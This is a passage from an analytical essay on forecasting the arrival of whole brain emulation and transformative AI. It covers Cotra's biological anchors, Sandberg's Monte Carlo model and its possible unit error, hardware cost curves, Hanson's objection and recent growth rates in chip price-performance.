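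The table gives her weights, along with the median requirements from Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, a summary of her work. The requirements are total operations for a training run, not operations per second.

| Hypothesis | Basis for the estimate | Median (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in one brain from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized neural network, feedback within seconds or minutes | 10^32 | 20% |
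| Genome | As many adjustable parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized neural network, feedback within hours or days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized neural network, feedback after months or years | 10^37 | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation in all animal nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than any of the hypotheses implies | No estimate | 10% |

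Epoch AI's summary gives the short-horizon hypothesis 15 percent and the long-horizon one 20 percent, the reverse of the weights in Cotra's text.

The evolution figure shows how rough such an anchor can be. Cotra multiplied about 10^16 seconds of evolution by 10^25 FLOP/s, her guess for the combined computation of all the nervous systems alive at a typical moment. She assumed 10^21 animals, each with about the computing power of a tiny worm. She gave each hypothesis a wide distribution around its central figure, often covering many orders of magnitude.

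She derived several of the weights from cumulative probabilities. She gave a 90 percent chance that the evolution hypothesis or one requiring less computation would work, and an 80 percent chance that the long-horizon hypothesis or one requiring less computation would. The 10 percent difference became the weight on evolution. An emulation forecaster could do the same by estimating how likely it is that each level or a coarser one will be enough. Splitting one level into two would then not change the probabilities for the other levels.

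Cotra also accounted for the fact that nobody had yet built transformative AI. She ruled out requirements below 10^23 FLOP, about what the game-playing system AlphaStar had used, and reduced the probability of those between 10^23 and 10^27 FLOP. She argued that if so little computation were enough, some company would probably have succeeded already. This removed about 30 percent of the probability from the lifetime hypothesis and 10 percent from the short-horizon hypothesis.

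The same argument is much weaker for emulation. A billion dollars already buys enough computing power to run a spiking model, but nobody has the human brain scan needed to build one. The absence of an emulation is therefore weak evidence about whether the spiking level would work.

To turn requirements into dates, Cotra assumed that the price of computing would halve about every 2.5 years, or fall tenfold every 8.3 years. She also assumed that spending would grow and that better algorithms would reduce the computation needed for a given result. She treated the 10 percent on "none of these" as no transformative AI this century, so her curve also stays below 1. The resulting probability of transformative AI was about 8 percent by 2030, 47 percent by 2050 and 78 percent by 2100, with a median of 2052.

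Holden Karnofsky agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard of this kind of forecast, but defended it as a way to bound AI timelines in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* entered forecasts from a tournament into Cotra's model. The model produced earlier dates than the same forecasters gave when they considered everything. People can therefore disagree with the distribution that their own inputs produce, perhaps because they expect obstacles that the model omits.

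Later revisions produced earlier dates. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, reports that Cotra had moved her own forecast up to 2040 by 2022. In 2023 Tom Davidson added the possibility that AI would speed up AI research, and the model's median moved from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox reran Davidson's version with newer data from Epoch AI and got 2030.

According to the retrospective, the largest error was in the forecast of algorithmic progress. Cotra had expected algorithms to become about 30 percent more efficient each year, based mainly on one study of image recognition, and had said she'd spent less time on this input than on any other. In the newer data, the gain was 200 percent a year. Including better hardware and higher spending, the effective computation available for training grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold.

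The expected rate was 1.8 years per order of magnitude, and the actual rate was just under one. A requirement twelve orders of magnitude away, roughly the gap assumed in the retrospective, would take about 22 years to reach at the expected rate and 12 at the actual rate.

The weights seem to have mattered much less for the centre of the distribution. Astral Codex Ten reports that keeping only the most plausible hypothesis, a brain-sized network with feedback within hours or days, barely changes the model's estimates, because the high and low hypotheses roughly cancel out. Weights on the outer levels can still determine how early or late the date might be, even when they cancel in the average. In the emulation example, keeping only the compartmental level moves the mean by about one year, from 2060 to 2061, but reduces the standard deviation from 15 years to 7.

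Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher whom the retrospective quotes, thought Cotra's model was overconfident for another reason. It gave probabilities to the training requirements but used single values for how fast computing got cheaper and algorithms improved. The model put less than a 10 percent chance on dates as early as the typical forecast of 2026. An emulation forecaster would make the same mistake by using only the 6.4-year trend. The worked example would then have three outcomes, 2043, 2068 and 2088, and would lose the 12.5 percent chance of affordable hardware by 2037.

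## A Monte Carlo model of emulation dates

A weighted mixture is easy to calculate by hand with three levels and two hardware trends. But six inputs with ten possible values each make a million combinations, and some inputs, such as the length of a research programme, vary continuously. Monte Carlo simulation samples from the possible combinations instead. A computer picks a random value for every input, calculates the resulting date, and repeats this many times. The share of dates before 2050 is an estimate of the probability of an emulation before 2050. Each level of detail is drawn in proportion to its weight, so a level with a 25 percent weight comes up in about a quarter of the draws.

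Sandberg built his 2014 model this way and ran 100,000 scenarios. With that many, sampling error shifts a probability near 50 percent by only about a third of a percentage point, so nearly all the uncertainty in the results comes from the inputs.

### The model as an algorithm

In the steps below, U is a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and Z is a random number from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The computer draws a new number each time one of these letters appears.

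1. Level of detail: R = 5 + Z, rounded to a whole level
2. Computing requirement: C = the roadmap's figure for level R
3. Budget in dollars: B = 10^(6 + 3U)
4. Computing power per dollar in year t: log₁₀ M(t) = a + b / (1 + e^(−c(t − d)))
5. Hardware date: the first year in which M(t) × B is at least C
6. Start of large-scale research: S = 2014 + 30U
7. Scanning date: S + |10 + 10Z|
8. Neuroscience date: S + |m + 30Z|
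9. Arrival date: the latest of the dates from steps 5, 7 and 8

Sandberg describes some of these steps loosely in words, so reproducing the model requires a few choices. For example, he places the average level "somewhere on the detailed electrophysiology side", and step 1 sets it to exactly level 5. Step 4 uses the standard formula for an S-shaped curve, which matches his description.

**Level and requirement.** The average level comes from the consensus at the 2007 workshop, and the spread is about one level. Half a level more or less in the average makes a considerable difference:

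| Level | Probability if the average is 5 | Probability if the average is 5.5 | Roadmap's requirement (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population or coarser | 7% | 2% | 10^15 for the population level |
| Spiking | 24% | 14% | 10^18 |
| Compartmental | 38% | 34% | 10^22 |
| Metabolome | 24% | 34% | 10^25 |
| Proteome | 6% | 14% | 10^26 |
| Protein complexes or finer | 1% | 2% | 10^27 or more |

The molecular levels have a total probability of 31 percent in one case and 50 percent in the other. Both figures are compatible with a consensus of "level 4 to 6" among about a dozen people.

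The model includes only processing. Sandberg left out storage because he thought it very likely that a project could afford enough memory many years before it could afford enough processing. At 2026 prices, memory still costs less than processing for the roadmap's spiking model, but the gap is small. Rubin chips providing 10^18 FLOP/s cost about $420 million, and 8,000 terabytes of their fast memory cost about $133 million. Event-driven software would make memory the larger cost, since it could cut the cost of processing to about $8 million without saving any memory.

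**Budget.** Because step 3 spreads the logarithm of the budget evenly, half of the projects have less than $32 million. The paper also calls this a truncated exponential distribution, which normally means something else, so anyone reproducing the model should spread the logarithm evenly. The budget covers only computing and not scanning, an omission that Sandberg suggests correcting.

**Hardware curve.** The program uses historical figures for computing power per dollar that Koh and Magee collected in 2006. For each scenario, it draws a new sample of the same size from these data, with replacement (a bootstrap), and fits an S-shaped curve to it. The curves fit the past slightly differently, and these small differences can become enormous by the end of the century. In 2100, the median curve gives 7.7 × 10^20 MIPS (million instructions per second) per dollar, and 90 percent of the curves lie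 between 1.3 × 10^9 and 3.0 × 10^46.

Toby Ord suggested setting the hardware date at the point where this curve, multiplied by the budget, crosses the requirement. Some S-shaped curves flatten before reaching the requirement, so those scenarios have no arrival date.

**Research.** Brain mapping was already well under way in 2014, but the start date in step 6 marks the change from small exploratory scans to an industrial effort aimed at a whole brain. Sandberg assumed that this change would happen in the 30 years after 2014, with every year equally likely. A forecaster who thinks it still hasn't happened by the end of 2026 should discard about two fifths of these start dates.

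He treats scanning as an engineering project comparable to the Human Genome Project, and draws its duration from a bell curve with a mean of ten years and a standard deviation of ten. About 16 percent of the draws are negative. The program removes their minus signs, which raises the average to nearly 12 years.

Sandberg considers neuroscience the hardest input to estimate and gives it a standard deviation of 30 years. The mean, m in step 8, matters little if it is small. If the program again takes absolute values, the average wait is 24 years when m is 0 and 25 years when m is 10.

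A deeper problem is that this input is hard to estimate from similar projects, which is the usual way to predict how long a project will take. Sandberg points out that nobody will know which projects are similar until scientists understand what kind of problem they are facing, and by then the estimate will be of little use. He hopes breaking the problem into parts will remove some of the uncertainty.

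### One scenario from start to finish

Suppose the first draw of Z is 0.3. The level is then 5.3, which rounds to 5, so the emulation is compartmental and needs 10^22 FLOP/s. If U is 0.4, the budget B is 10^7.2 dollars, or about $16 million.

The hardware curve is in MIPS, so the requirement must be too. If one instruction does about the work of one floating-point operation, 10^22 FLOP/s is 10^16 MIPS. Dividing this by the budget gives 10^8.8 MIPS per dollar.

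For the hardware curve, take

log₁₀ M(t) = −6 + 18 / (1 + e^(−0.04(t − 2024)))

This curve gives about 1 MIPS per dollar in 2007, as in the roadmap. It rises fastest in 2024, at one order of magnitude every 5.6 years, then slows towards a ceiling of 10^12 MIPS per dollar. It reaches 10^8.8 in 2062. If growth had continued at its 2024 rate, it would have reached that level in 2056, so the slowdown delays this project by six years.

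Now suppose U is 0.5 for the research start, so research begins in 2029. For scanning, Z is −1.6 and the formula gives 10 − 16 = −6. The absolute value is six years, so the scanner is ready in 2035. For neuroscience, m = 10 and Z = 0.5 give 25 years and a date of 2054. Computing becomes affordable in 2062, eight years after everything else is ready. This is the latest of the three dates, so the emulation arrives then.

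The same scenario with a different first draw shows how much depends on the level:

| Level drawn | Hardware date | Arrival date | Last to arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking | 2034 | 2054 | Neuroscience |
| Compartmental | 2062 | 2062 | Computing |
| Metabolome | 2136 | 2136 | Computing |
| Proteome | Never | Never | None |

Moving from the spiking to the compartmental level raises the computing requirement by four orders of magnitude but delays the arrival date by only eight years, because most of the extra wait for hardware overlaps with the wait for neuroscience. Moving from the compartmental to the metabolome level raises the requirement by another three orders of magnitude and delays arrival by 74 years, because computing power per dollar is by then close to its ceiling. A proteome-level emulation would need 10^12.8 MIPS per dollar, which is above the ceiling.

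### Dates in the main run

In Sandberg's main run, the median arrival date is 2064, and the middle half of the dates fall between 2053 and 2080. Arrival before 2030 is very unlikely. The probability is only 2.4 percent by 2040 but reaches 25 percent by 2053. The distribution has a longer tail on the late side, with the upper quartile 16 years after the median and the lower quartile 11 years before it.

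These percentages exclude the 20 percent of scenarios in which the hardware never becomes good enough. If those count as failures, the model gives roughly a 40 percent chance of an emulation by 2064. People who quote the result tend to omit this condition. *Everything and More*, a paper in *The Journal of Philosophy* that is sceptical of whole brain emulation, reports that Sandberg is 50 percent confident it will arrive by 2064. It also attributes his estimate to the success of connectomics, the mapping of neural wiring. The model represents scanning only as a guess about when a large project will begin and how long it will take, and includes no measure of connectomics' success.

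Computing was the last condition to be met in 56 percent of scenarios, neuroscience in 35 percent and scanning in 8 percent. Sandberg calls these shares "highly model-dependent". Scanning is rarely last, mainly because it starts in the same year as the neuroscience and takes about half as long on average. The same program would give very different shares if scanning were assumed to take 30 years.

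Early arrivals in the model have a wide range of computing requirements. A large budget or fast hardware improvement can produce an early date, as can a low requirement, so early emulations need not be coarse. In the invented scenario, the spiking emulation arrives in 2054 on a budget of $16 million. With $1 billion, the hardware for the compartmental emulation would be affordable in 2048, and that emulation would also arrive in 2054, so the date alone would not distinguish the two. An early arrival also requires research to start soon and go well, which does not depend on the level of detail.

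Emulations that arrive later tend to require more demanding levels of detail. This makes sense because research has to start by 2044 in the model, which limits how long neuroscience can delay emulation. With m between 0 and 10, the necessary neuroscience arrives after 2100 in only 2 or 3 percent of all scenarios, and the necessary scanning practically never arrives that late. Sandberg gives a chance of about 10 percent that emulation succeeds after this century. Most of that 10 percent must come from scenarios in which computing is the obstacle, and a requirement of 10^25 FLOP/s is much more likely to cause such a delay than one of 10^18.

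If there is still no emulation by 2060, scenarios that require molecular detail will make up a larger share of the model's remaining scenarios than they did at the start. A forecaster should therefore treat the delay as weak evidence that emulation requires a demanding level of detail. The evidence is weak because slow neuroscience would explain the delay equally well in many scenarios.

Sandberg recommends taking the median of 2064 with "a great deal of salt". He describes the model as largely a combination of given probability distributions, which in this case are his own guesses. The hardware curve is based on data and the level on an informal poll, but the budget, the research start and the two research times are judgements. Running 100,000 scenarios doesn't make those judgements any better, but the model lets readers see what follows from them and replace any that seem wrong, including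 the assumption that most of the inputs vary independently.

### How many emulations arrive at once

The model also estimates how common emulations could be when the first one appears. Sandberg calls this overshoot, and defines it as the number of emulations that $1 million of computing can run at the time of arrival:

overshoot = M(T) × $1,000,000 / C

Here T is the arrival date. He chose $1 million because a human-level emulation at about that price would begin to compete economically with human workers. With an overshoot of 1,000, a project could run a thousand emulations for the same money, or run fewer of them faster, up to the point where the work can't be divided among more processors.

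If computing is the last condition to be met, overshoot is always small. The whole budget buys exactly one emulation on the hardware date, so the formula reduces to $1 million divided by the budget. Overshoot then ranges from 0.001 for a $1 billion project to 1 for a $1 million project. The compartmental emulation in the invented scenario has an overshoot of about 0.06, because running one costs $16 million.

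If neuroscience or scanning is the last requirement met, computing keeps getting cheaper in the meantime. In the spiking version of the scenario, affordable hardware could run the emulation in 2034, but the neuroscience isn't ready until 2054. Computing power per dollar grows about a thousandfold in those 20 years, and the overshoot on arrival is about 70. If the neuroscience had taken 60 years instead of 25, the emulation would have arrived in 2089 with an overshoot of about 57,000.

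The largest overshoots therefore occur when emulation requires little computing power and the scientific breakthrough comes late. The low requirement brings the hardware date forward, and the late breakthrough leaves more time for prices to fall afterwards. Late scanning can have the same effect, but scanning delays in the model are usually shorter. AI researchers use the term "hardware overhang" for such a surplus, in which adequate computers exist long before the software to run on them.

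In the densest half of Sandberg's scenarios, the overshoot is below 1,000. He gives an overshoot of several billion at the 25 percent mark and 10^16 at the 10 percent mark, apparently counting from the top. At 10^16, $1 million would pay for more than a million emulations for every person alive today.

Sandberg doubts how plausible such scenarios are, and there is good reason to give them very little weight, because they depend on the most optimistic hardware curves. The upper end of the model's range for 2100 is 3.0 × 10^46 MIPS (3 × 10^52 instructions per second) per dollar. He cites an estimate that a computer which stored its bits in single atoms could reach about 10^40 operations per second per kilogram, so a dollar would have to buy the output of three trillion kilograms of such computers. The model's finding that a long wait for neuroscience makes a sudden abundance of emulations more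 likely is more credible than its estimate of the size of that effect.

Electricity could limit that abundance. Sandberg fitted similar S-shaped curves to data on the energy efficiency of computers and combined them with the arrival dates. Most of the resulting emulations use much more power than a biological brain, and a few use more electricity than the whole world produces. The model ignores the cost of energy when it calculates dates, so a scenario can count as a success even if nobody could pay to run the emulation.

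From about 2050, many of his efficiency curves also approach or pass the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. If each operation erased only one bit, a compartmental emulation at the roadmap's figure of 10^22 operations a second would need at least 29 watts at room temperature, compared with roughly 20 watts for a human brain. A metabolome-level emulation would need at least 29 kilowatts. Ordinary floating-point operations erase many bits each, which raises the minimum. Computers can get below the limit only by using reversible operations, which don't erase information.

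### A possible error of a factor of a million

Sandberg writes in the paper that an emulation is unlikely to be feasible if it needs more than 10^27 MIPS, which he describes as "roughly proteome level". Since MIPS counts millions of instructions, this is 10^33 instructions per second, but the roadmap's figure for the proteome level is 10^26 FLOP/s. This discrepancy raises a question about the whole calculation.

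The gap is seven orders of magnitude, too large for the difference between instructions and floating-point operations to explain. By Sandberg and Bostrom's figures, a dollar bought about 1 MIPS or 2.33 million FLOP/s in 2007, so the two units differed only by a factor of about two. One of the seven orders of magnitude may come from loose wording, as 10^27 is the roadmap's figure for the next level, protein complexes. The other six look like the result of a missing conversion from operations to millions of operations.

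This could have happened in two ways. The paper may only have mislabelled its requirements as MIPS when they are really in FLOP/s, in which case the arrival dates are unaffected. Or the program may have compared requirements in FLOP/s with hardware in MIPS, which would have overstated the computing needed for every emulation by a factor of a million.

Improving hardware by six orders of magnitude takes 22 years at the roadmap's supercomputer rate of 3.7 years per order and 38 years at its commodity rate of 6.4 years. At the roadmap's rate for hardware measured in MIPS, 5.6 years per order, it takes 34 years. The model's median curve is somewhat faster than the MIPS rate, averaging about 4.5 years per order until 2100 if it starts from 1 MIPS per dollar in 2007, so six orders take about 27 years.

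If the error is in the calculation, correcting it would bring hardware dates forward by roughly these amounts. The median arrival date would move less, because neuroscience or scanning would be last in more of the scenarios, and neither would arrive any earlier. Some scenarios that now fail would also succeed, possibly at late dates, which would push the median later. In the invented scenario, meeting an uncorrected requirement of 10^22 MIPS would take 10^14.8 MIPS per dollar. That is far above the curve's ceiling, so an emulation that should arrive in 2062 would never arrive.

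The share of scenarios that never succeed, 20 percent, suggests an error in the calculation. In 95 percent of the main run's curves, a dollar buys at least 1.3 × 10^9 MIPS in 2100. With the units converted correctly, a compartmental emulation needs 10^16 MIPS, so a project with $8 million could afford one by then under any of those curves. Nearly all the failures would have to come from the molecular levels or the smallest budgets, and 20 percent seems high for those cases alone.

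The paper's alternative run, which uses an older data set, suggests the opposite. Its median curve reaches only 6.4 × 10^8 million operations per second per dollar in 2100. If the conversion were missing, a compartmental emulation would need at least 10^13 even with a $1 billion budget. A large majority of scenarios should then have failed, but Sandberg reports that 51 percent did.

Both checks involve guesses about the average level and the shape of the distribution of curves, so they can't settle whether the mistake is in the label or in the calculation, and the text of the paper doesn't show which it is. Anyone with the original Matlab program could find out in a few minutes. Without it, the safest course is to rerun the model with every quantity in FLOP/s and, until someone does, to treat the median of 2064 as possibly too late because of a calculation error.

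## How the assumed hardware curve changes the answer

The 2064 median comes from fitting S-shaped curves to Koh and Magee's record of computing power per dollar. In two appendices, Sandberg repeats the simulation, changing only the hardware model. One run fits the same shape to the older data in Nordhaus's *The Progress of Computing* (2001). The other fits a pure exponential, which never levels off.

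| Hardware model | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile | Never enough computing | Computing arrives last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-curve, Koh and Magee's data | 2053 | 2064 | 2080 | 20% | 56% |
| S-curve, Nordhaus's data | 2047 | 2059 | 2074 | 51% | 32% |
| Pure exponential | 2101 | 2115 | 2129 | 0% | In most scenarios |

In each run, the middle half of the dates spans 27 or 28 years, but the medians differ between runs by up to 56 years. Someone who saw only one run would therefore badly underestimate how uncertain the date is.

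### Why the exponential gives the latest dates

It seems odd that removing a ceiling should delay emulation by half a century. Sandberg explains that the exponential follows the long-run trend and misses the faster growth after 2000. A pure exponential has to fit a single growth rate to the whole record, which goes back to mechanical calculators, and those improved slowly. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015), using an extended version of Koh and Magee's data, gives about 20 years per order of magnitude before 1940, five years since then, and four between 2000 and 2014. In a 2002 version of the paper, Nordhaus found growth of 30 to 35 percent a year since 1900 but close to 50 percent since 1940.

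Suppose, as a simplification of the historical record, that computing per dollar grew tenfold every 20 years from 1892 to 1940 and every five years from 1940 to 2004. The best-fitting straight line through yearly data points on a logarithmic graph rises one order of magnitude every 7.1 years. Because the record bends upwards, the line passes below it at both ends, and by 2004 it is 1.8 orders of magnitude too low. The line reaches a level ten orders above the true 2004 figure in 2087, compared with 2054 if growth continues at five years per order.

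Computing is already much cheaper than a line like this implies. If a dollar bought 1 MIPS in 2004, the line gives about 22 MIPS per dollar in 2026. The general-purpose cores of a Rubin GPU provide about 2,400 MIPS per dollar, counting one floating-point operation as one instruction. Starting the line from the real price, at the same growth rate, would make its dates about 14 years earlier.

The exponential run also gives some evidence for the possible unit error of a factor of a million. At $32 million, the median budget in Sandberg's model, a compartmental emulation needs 10^8.5 MIPS per dollar, which the simplified line reaches in 2077. If the program mistakenly compared FLOP/s with MIPS, the date would be 2119, much closer to the published 2115. With an average level of 5.5 instead of 5, the two dates become 2087 and 2130, and 2115 is still closer to the later one.

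This is moderate evidence that the calculation itself is wrong, at least in this run. The results of the Nordhaus run, which used an earlier version of the program, are more consistent with correct units. If the mistake came in with the newer data, some of the difference between the runs comes from the mistake rather than from the shape of the curve.

### Fitting a ceiling without a slowdown

If the logarithm of computing power follows an S-curve, its growth speeds up until the midpoint and then slows down, with the second half mirroring the first. A program can estimate the ceiling only if the data give some sign of where the midpoint is, and Koh and Magee's data don't. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) analysed six of Koh and Magee's series, which cover the storage, transmission and processing of information. In all six, growth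 had sped up over time, and an accelerating curve fitted significantly better than an exponential with a constant growth rate.

The ceiling therefore comes largely from the formula. Consider two curves for MIPS per dollar, the first of which is the one from the invented scenario in the Monte Carlo section:

log₁₀ M(t) = −6 + 18 / (1 + e^(−0.04(t − 2024)))

log₁₀ M(t) = −6 + 27 / (1 + e^(−0.04(t − 2037.6)))

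Between 1900 and 2004, the two curves never differ by more than a factor of 1.6, so it would be hard to tell them apart using noisy historical prices. But the first levels off at 10^12 MIPS per dollar and the second at 10^21, and they give very different hardware dates for the invented $16 million project. The last column follows the first curve until 2024, then holds growth constant at one order of magnitude every 5.6 years.

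| Level | Ceiling of 10^12 | Ceiling of 10^21 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking | 2034 | 2027 | 2034 |
| Compartmental | 2062 | 2042 | 2056 |
| Metabolome | 2136 | 2054 | 2073 |
| Proteome | Never | 2058 | 2078 |

Newer data help only once the forecaster has decided which operations count. For 2026, the first curve gives 2,300 MIPS per dollar and the second gives 26,000. Rubin's general-purpose cores match the first curve almost exactly, while its tensor cores reach about 73,000 with 16-bit numbers, well above the second. The choice between these curves therefore depends partly on whether brain simulation software can use tensor cores.

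Nagy and colleagues had the same difficulty with curves that have no ceiling. They compared a double exponential, two exponentials joined at a break, and a power function that reaches infinity in a finite year. All three fit past data closely, but their extrapolations "diverge wildly". Infinite computing power is impossible, so the power function must fail at some point, but the data don't show when.

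Other research gives little support to using an S-curve over a whole century. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) reviews earlier work and concludes that S-curves can describe a technology's progress over short periods but do not hold up in the long term. This is a reason to doubt any particular ceiling, but it doesn't show that computing will keep getting cheaper forever, because no technology has a record long enough to test that.

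### Hanson's objection

Robin Hanson objected to the ceiling soon after Sandberg released the model. He was responding to an earlier version, based on Nordhaus's data, with a median of 2059. His argument has three steps:

1. The S-curve puts a permanent floor under the cost of computing, and in that version costs come close to the floor by about 2040.
2. The budget of an emulation project never grows, however rich the world becomes.
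3. Together, these assumptions imply a large chance that growing a brain will always be cheaper than computing one.

Hanson finds the third step wildly implausible. He accepts that physics sets limits and that progress may slow. But he sees no reason for costs to stop falling while computers are still far more expensive than brains, which evolution has probably not made as efficient as possible. A fixed budget also suggests that economic growth will stop.

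The budget assumption is the easiest to check. Sandberg's model allows at most $1 billion. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the leading AI supercomputer already had hardware worth about $7 billion in March 2025, and the cost of such machines had been growing 1.9-fold a year. An emulation project might never attract that much money, but people will clearly pay more than $1 billion for a computer.

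A budget that grows 3 percent a year after inflation grows tenfold in 78 years. Added to the roadmap's commodity rate, this growth reduces the time per order of magnitude only from 6.4 to 5.9 years, so it changes most dates modestly, but it affects the failures much more. If a project has a tenth of the money it needs when computing stops getting cheaper, it has to wait 78 years, whereas in Sandberg's model it waits forever.

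The floor on the cost of computation is harder to dismiss. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, derives it from energy costs. It multiplies the most operations a computer could perform per joule by the number of joules a dollar buys, then spreads the cost over ten years. The result is 10^23 FLOP per year for each dollar of hardware, or about 3.2 × 10^15 FLOP/s, which is 100,000 times the model's starting value.

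At that ceiling, $1 million would buy 3.2 × 10^21 FLOP/s. This is plenty for a spiking emulation or one with five compartments per neuron, but only about a third of the roadmap's compartmental figure. A budget of $1 billion would buy about a third of what the metabolome level requires. If budgets never grow, a serious estimate of the limits can therefore put some emulations permanently out of reach. But these budgets fall short by only about a factor of three, and $3.2 billion would be enough for the metabolome level. The estimate is also rough. Cheaper energy would raise the ceiling, and some other bottleneck could take effect first.

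Hanson's comparison with biology is strongest for coarse emulations. A brain's proteins interact without any calculation, while a computer may need thousands of operations to represent each interaction. Simulating a brain molecule by molecule could therefore remain more expensive than growing one, even if computers became much better than brains at useful work. That would make permanent failure plausible at the molecular levels but not at the spiking level.

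Sandberg's exponential run partly addresses the S-curve's floor on the cost of computing. In the appendix, he concedes that the S-curve rests on a "pessimistic assumption" about this cost, since a rich enough civilisation might be able to afford vast resources. The exponential removes the floor, so every scenario eventually succeeds. But the run keeps the budget limit, and it also changes the growth rate, so its 51-year delay can't be used to estimate the floor's effect.

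The invented project allows a cleaner comparison because its "no ceiling" column keeps the 2024 growth rate. Removing the ceiling of 10^12 moves the compartmental date only six years earlier and leaves the spiking date unchanged, but it moves the metabolome date 63 years earlier and makes the proteome level affordable in 2078 instead of never. Hanson's objection therefore matters most to forecasters who give the molecular levels a lot of weight.

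Sandberg also considered faster exponentials. A forecaster could extrapolate only from the data after a chosen year, but Sandberg warns that choosing a year near the end of the data can justify almost any growth rate. He expects fast growth to make scanning and neuroscience the main obstacles more often, and reports that double exponential or hyperbolic curves have roughly the same effect.

### Counting the scenarios that fail

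The published percentiles are dates conditional on success, so they leave out the failures. Including the failures scales down every cumulative probability, as the weight on "never" did in the mixture.

In the main run, 80 percent of scenarios succeed, and the published curve covers only those. The median over all scenarios is therefore the 62.5th percentile of the published curve (0.5 / 0.8). That lies between the published median of 2064 and the upper quartile of 2080, probably around 2071.

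With Nordhaus's data, the overall probability never exceeds 49 percent, so there is no median date. In the table below, figures marked "about" are interpolated between published percentiles.

| By | Koh and Magee, successes only | Koh and Magee, all scenarios | Nordhaus, successes only | Nordhaus, all scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2040 | 2.4% | 1.9% | 10% | 5% |
| 2053 | 25% | 20% | About 38% | About 18% |
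| 2064 | 50% | 40% | About 58% | About 29% |
| 2074 | About 66% | About 52% | 75% | 37% |

The Nordhaus run looks five years more optimistic in the published medians, which leave out failures. With failures included, it gives a higher probability of emulation only until about 2050. Its early dates are partly a result of its low ceiling. If computing has almost stopped getting cheaper by 2040, most projects that can't afford an emulation by about then never will. Computing is also less often the last requirement to be met, because the scenarios with the hardest computing problems have been excluded as failures.

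The exponential run's rank also changes. It gives the latest median by far, but its probability keeps rising towards 100 percent, passing the Nordhaus run's 49 percent limit shortly before 2115 and probably the main run's 80 percent in the early 2130s. A forecaster who wants to know whether emulation will ever happen would rank the three runs differently from one who needs a date for planning.

Dropping the failures also changes the mix of levels. Suppose the curve has a ceiling of 10^12 MIPS per dollar and budgets vary from $1 million to $1 billion, the range in Sandberg's model. A metabolome emulation needs 10^19 MIPS, so the third of projects with $10 million or less can never afford it. For the proteome level, the threshold is $100 million, which excludes two thirds of projects. The first column of figures uses the probabilities for an average level of 5.

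| Level | Share of all scenarios | Never affordable | Share of successes | Median hardware date, successes only | Median hardware date, all scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population or coarser | 7% | None | 8% | Past | Past |
| Spiking | 24% | None | 28% | 2032 | 2032 |
| Compartmental | 38% | None | 44% | 2060 | 2060 |
| Metabolome | 24% | One third | 18% | 2095 | 2113 |
| Proteome | 6% | Two thirds | 2% | 2113 | Never |
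| Protein complexes or finer | 1% | All | 0% | None | Never |

About 13 percent of the scenarios fail, all of them at molecular levels. These levels make up 31 percent of scenarios but only 21 percent of successes. The successful molecular projects also have unusually large budgets, so their dates are earlier than those of a typical project at the same level.

A graph that shows only successes therefore makes the level of detail look less important than it is. In this example, going from the metabolome to the proteome level appears to delay emulation by 18 years, from 2095 to 2113. The larger effect, which the graph omits, is that the chance of permanent failure doubles. Because Sandberg's hardware curves also vary, his successes at demanding levels must include a disproportionate share of optimistic curves.

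A weighted mixture can avoid this problem by keeping a separate probability of "never" for each level of neural detail. A single overall figure, such as 20 percent, does not show that a spiking emulation might be almost certain to become affordable while a proteome emulation probably never will.

### Current growth rates and the remaining gap

Even without a ceiling, small differences in growth rate add up over a long wait. The best recent measurement comes from Epoch AI, which estimated the performance and price of AI chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025, weighted by the number sold. Performance per dollar grew by 49 percent a year after inflation, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36 to 66 percent. At that rate, a tenfold improvement takes 5.8 years, with a range of 4.5 to 7.5.

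A project with $1 million would get about 10^15 FLOP/s from complete racks of Rubin GPUs. Emulation at the spiking level requires three orders of magnitude more, and at the metabolome level ten. The next table shows how long each gap would take to close at various measured rates of hardware improvement.

| Measurement | Growth per year | Years per order | Wait for 3 orders | Wait for 10 orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
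| Epoch AI, chips sold 2023–2025 | 49% | 5.8 | 17 years | 58 years |
| Upper end of its interval | 66% | 4.5 | 14 years | 45 years |
| Lower end of its interval | 36% | 7.5 | 22 years | 75 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 16-bit | 41% | 6.7 | 20 years | 67 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 32-bit | 31% | 8.5 | 25 years | 85 years |
| Epoch AI, GPUs released 2006–2021 | 33% | 8.2 | 25 years | 82 years |
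| AI Impacts, cheapest hardware 2011–2017 | 15–26% | 10–16 | 30–48 years | 100–160 years |

Epoch AI's interval for the growth rate alone leaves the spiking date uncertain by nearly nine years and the metabolome date by about 30. The seven orders of magnitude between the two levels take 32 years at the fast end of the interval and 52 at the slow end. A better estimate of the growth rate would therefore be much more useful to someone who expects an emulation to need molecular detail.

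The roadmap's commodity rate of 6.4 years falls well within Epoch AI's interval. The peak-speed rate of 4.2 years is slightly too fast to fit the interval, and the 8.5-year rate for 32-bit arithmetic is too slow. *To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026) found that the price of 16-bit computing fell by 30 percent a year, or about 6.5 years per order of magnitude. This agreement is weaker than it looks because the paper also used an Epoch AI data set.

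These recent rates are faster than the one Epoch AI found earlier, when performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years across 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. The difference doesn't prove that progress has sped up, because the two studies measure different things. The earlier one weighted each GPU model equally and used 32-bit performance, while the later one tracks what buyers spent and uses the peak speed of AI chips, adjusted for the bit length of the numbers.

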